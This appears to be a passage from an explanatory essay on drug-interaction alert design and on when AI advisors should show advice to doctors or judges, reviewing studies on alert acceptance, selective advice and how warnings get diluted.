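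*The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before a Baltimore hospital limited its drug interaction alerts to severe ones with the five months after. Among orders that triggered a single alert, the acceptance rate for interaction alerts rose from 2.1% to 3.9%. This could have happened without any change in doctors' behaviour, because the hospital may have removed the alerts they accepted least often. For example, if three quarters of the alerts had been intermediate, and doctors had always accepted 1.5% of those and 3.9% of severe ones, the average before the change would have been 2.1%.

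The hospital had also hoped doctors would pay more attention to its other alerts. They still accepted only 7.7% of alerts about duplicate drugs, and the share of allergy alerts they accepted fell from 21.4% to 17.9%.

With the change, doctors cancelled 175 orders in response to interaction alerts instead of 398, even though the acceptance rate nearly doubled. The researchers did not measure what happened to patients, so it is unclear whether the change reduced excessive caution by preventing mostly needless cancellations or did harm by letting serious interactions through.

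Some hospitals use people to filter the alerts. In *Detection of Drug-Related Problems through a Clinical Decision Support System*, pharmacists reviewed 1,554 critical alerts and contacted the doctor about only 38% of them. Doctors accepted 71% of the resulting recommendations, compared with 58% of those from less critical alerts. The figures suggest that doctors listen to well-chosen warnings, but they don't measure whether the warnings made doctors appropriately careful.

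### Staying silent and letting people judge first

A tiered system sorts alerts by danger, but an advisor could also stay silent when the user is already likely to make a sound decision. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) tested a version of this idea with 1,096 people recruited online. Participants estimated the chance that each of 50 defendants would break the terms of their release. Software trained on earlier participants' estimates then showed a risk score only when the score was likely to be more accurate than the person, which happened for 37% of the estimates.

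The researchers counted a defendant as high-risk when the final estimate was above 30%:

| When participants saw the score | Harmless defendants rated high-risk | Defendants who broke the terms rated low-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 52.6% | 36.3% |
| Always, after a first estimate | 38.0% | 41.8% |
| Only when it was likely to help | 22.9% | 51.4% |

Discrimination, measured as it was for the invented drug advisors, was about 0.3 without the score, 0.5 when people always saw it and 0.7 when they saw it selectively. Selective advice also made people more lenient. About a third of these defendants broke the terms, so selective advice would produce about 102 fewer false alarms and 31 more missed dangers per 1,000 defendants than constant advice. That is an improvement unless a missed danger is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. But the participants only estimated risks, and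 they might have weighed other considerations if they were deciding on bail.

Withholding scores did not help by itself. When the software picked at random which scores to show, predictions were less accurate than when it showed them all. Participants in that group also followed the advice more closely the less often they received it, so rare advice may do more damage when it is wrong.

The rule for when to give advice also matters. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) describes software that gives a recommendation only if it estimates at least a 50% chance that the person will accept it. This avoids recommendations that would probably be rejected, but an overcautious doctor who tends to reject advice to prescribe would seldom receive that advice.

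Another common remedy is to have people make their own estimate before they see the software's score, as Noti and Chen's participants always did. An earlier experiment had found that people predicted best this way. Raees and Papangelis also list "cognitive forcing", which makes people think about a problem before they accept an answer, among the methods that improved reliance on AI. But 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed used novices, and the remedy has limits. When Noti and Chen reanalysed the earlier experiment, they found that people's first estimates had been more accurate than the software's 36% of the time. In about a third of those cases, people then changed their estimate for the worse.

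People's first judgements may also become less independent as they repeatedly use an advisor. The software in Noti and Chen's experiment never predicted a risk of zero. People who always saw its scores almost stopped making zero their own first estimate, while those who never saw them estimated zero 10.5% of the time and were unusually accurate when they did. People who received selective advice continued to estimate zero.

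One way to keep a person's judgment independent is to never show them the advice. *Beyond AI advice* compares an advisor with an approach in which a human and an AI judge each case separately and a second human decides when they disagree. If each human is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the three together are right about 83% of the time. This approach takes more staff, and the comparison covers accuracy, not caution. The approach might still reduce blame, since jurors were more forgiving of a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's finding.

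### The case against softer warnings

Some dangers justify a great deal of caution. Suppose a drug does 1 unit of good in most patients but kills a few, and each death counts as 9,999 units of harm. The threshold for refusing it is then a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, above which prescribing does more harm than good on average. If a patient's risk is 1 in 1,000, prescribing does about 9 units of net harm on average. A doctor would be right to refuse the drug to every such patient, even though 999 in 1,000 would have taken it safely and almost every refusal would look needless afterwards.

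An ordinary trial could easily fail to show the value of such a warning, because among 1,090 prescriptions at this risk, only about one patient would die, and quite possibly none. Researchers therefore have to score each decision by the known risk rather than the patient's outcome.

Adding minor risks to a warning can also make the overall danger seem less severe. Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertisements*, played 804 people either a 78-second antidepressant advertisement or a version three seconds shorter that left out three minor side effects. People who heard the full list judged the side effects to be less severe overall, although they remembered more of the serious ones. Across six such comparisons with 2,855 people, the average effect was *d* = 0.285.

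Sivanathan and Kakkar argue that people average the severity of side effects instead of adding it up. Someone who rates a stroke at 9 out of 10 and a dry mouth at 1 would rate the pair at 5, so mentioning the dry mouth dilutes the perceived severity. In a further test, printing the serious side effects in large, bold red type removed this dilution. Listing minor side effects did not directly change how attractive people found the drugs, so the effect on decisions may be small.

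Two-sided advice adds the harm of going untreated rather than a list of trivial side effects, and these experiments did not test whether adding that harm also dilutes a serious warning. A doctor in a hurry might plausibly give the warning less weight. A designer could reduce this risk by stating the worst harm first and most prominently, giving its probability, and leaving out minor harms.

The three-group test would show whether two-sided advice had worked. If the advice led doctors to treat more low-risk patients but no more high-risk ones, it would have removed excessive caution. If it raised treatment equally among low-risk and high-risk patients, it would only have made doctors bolder, which could be worse than the original problem when the drug occasionally kills.
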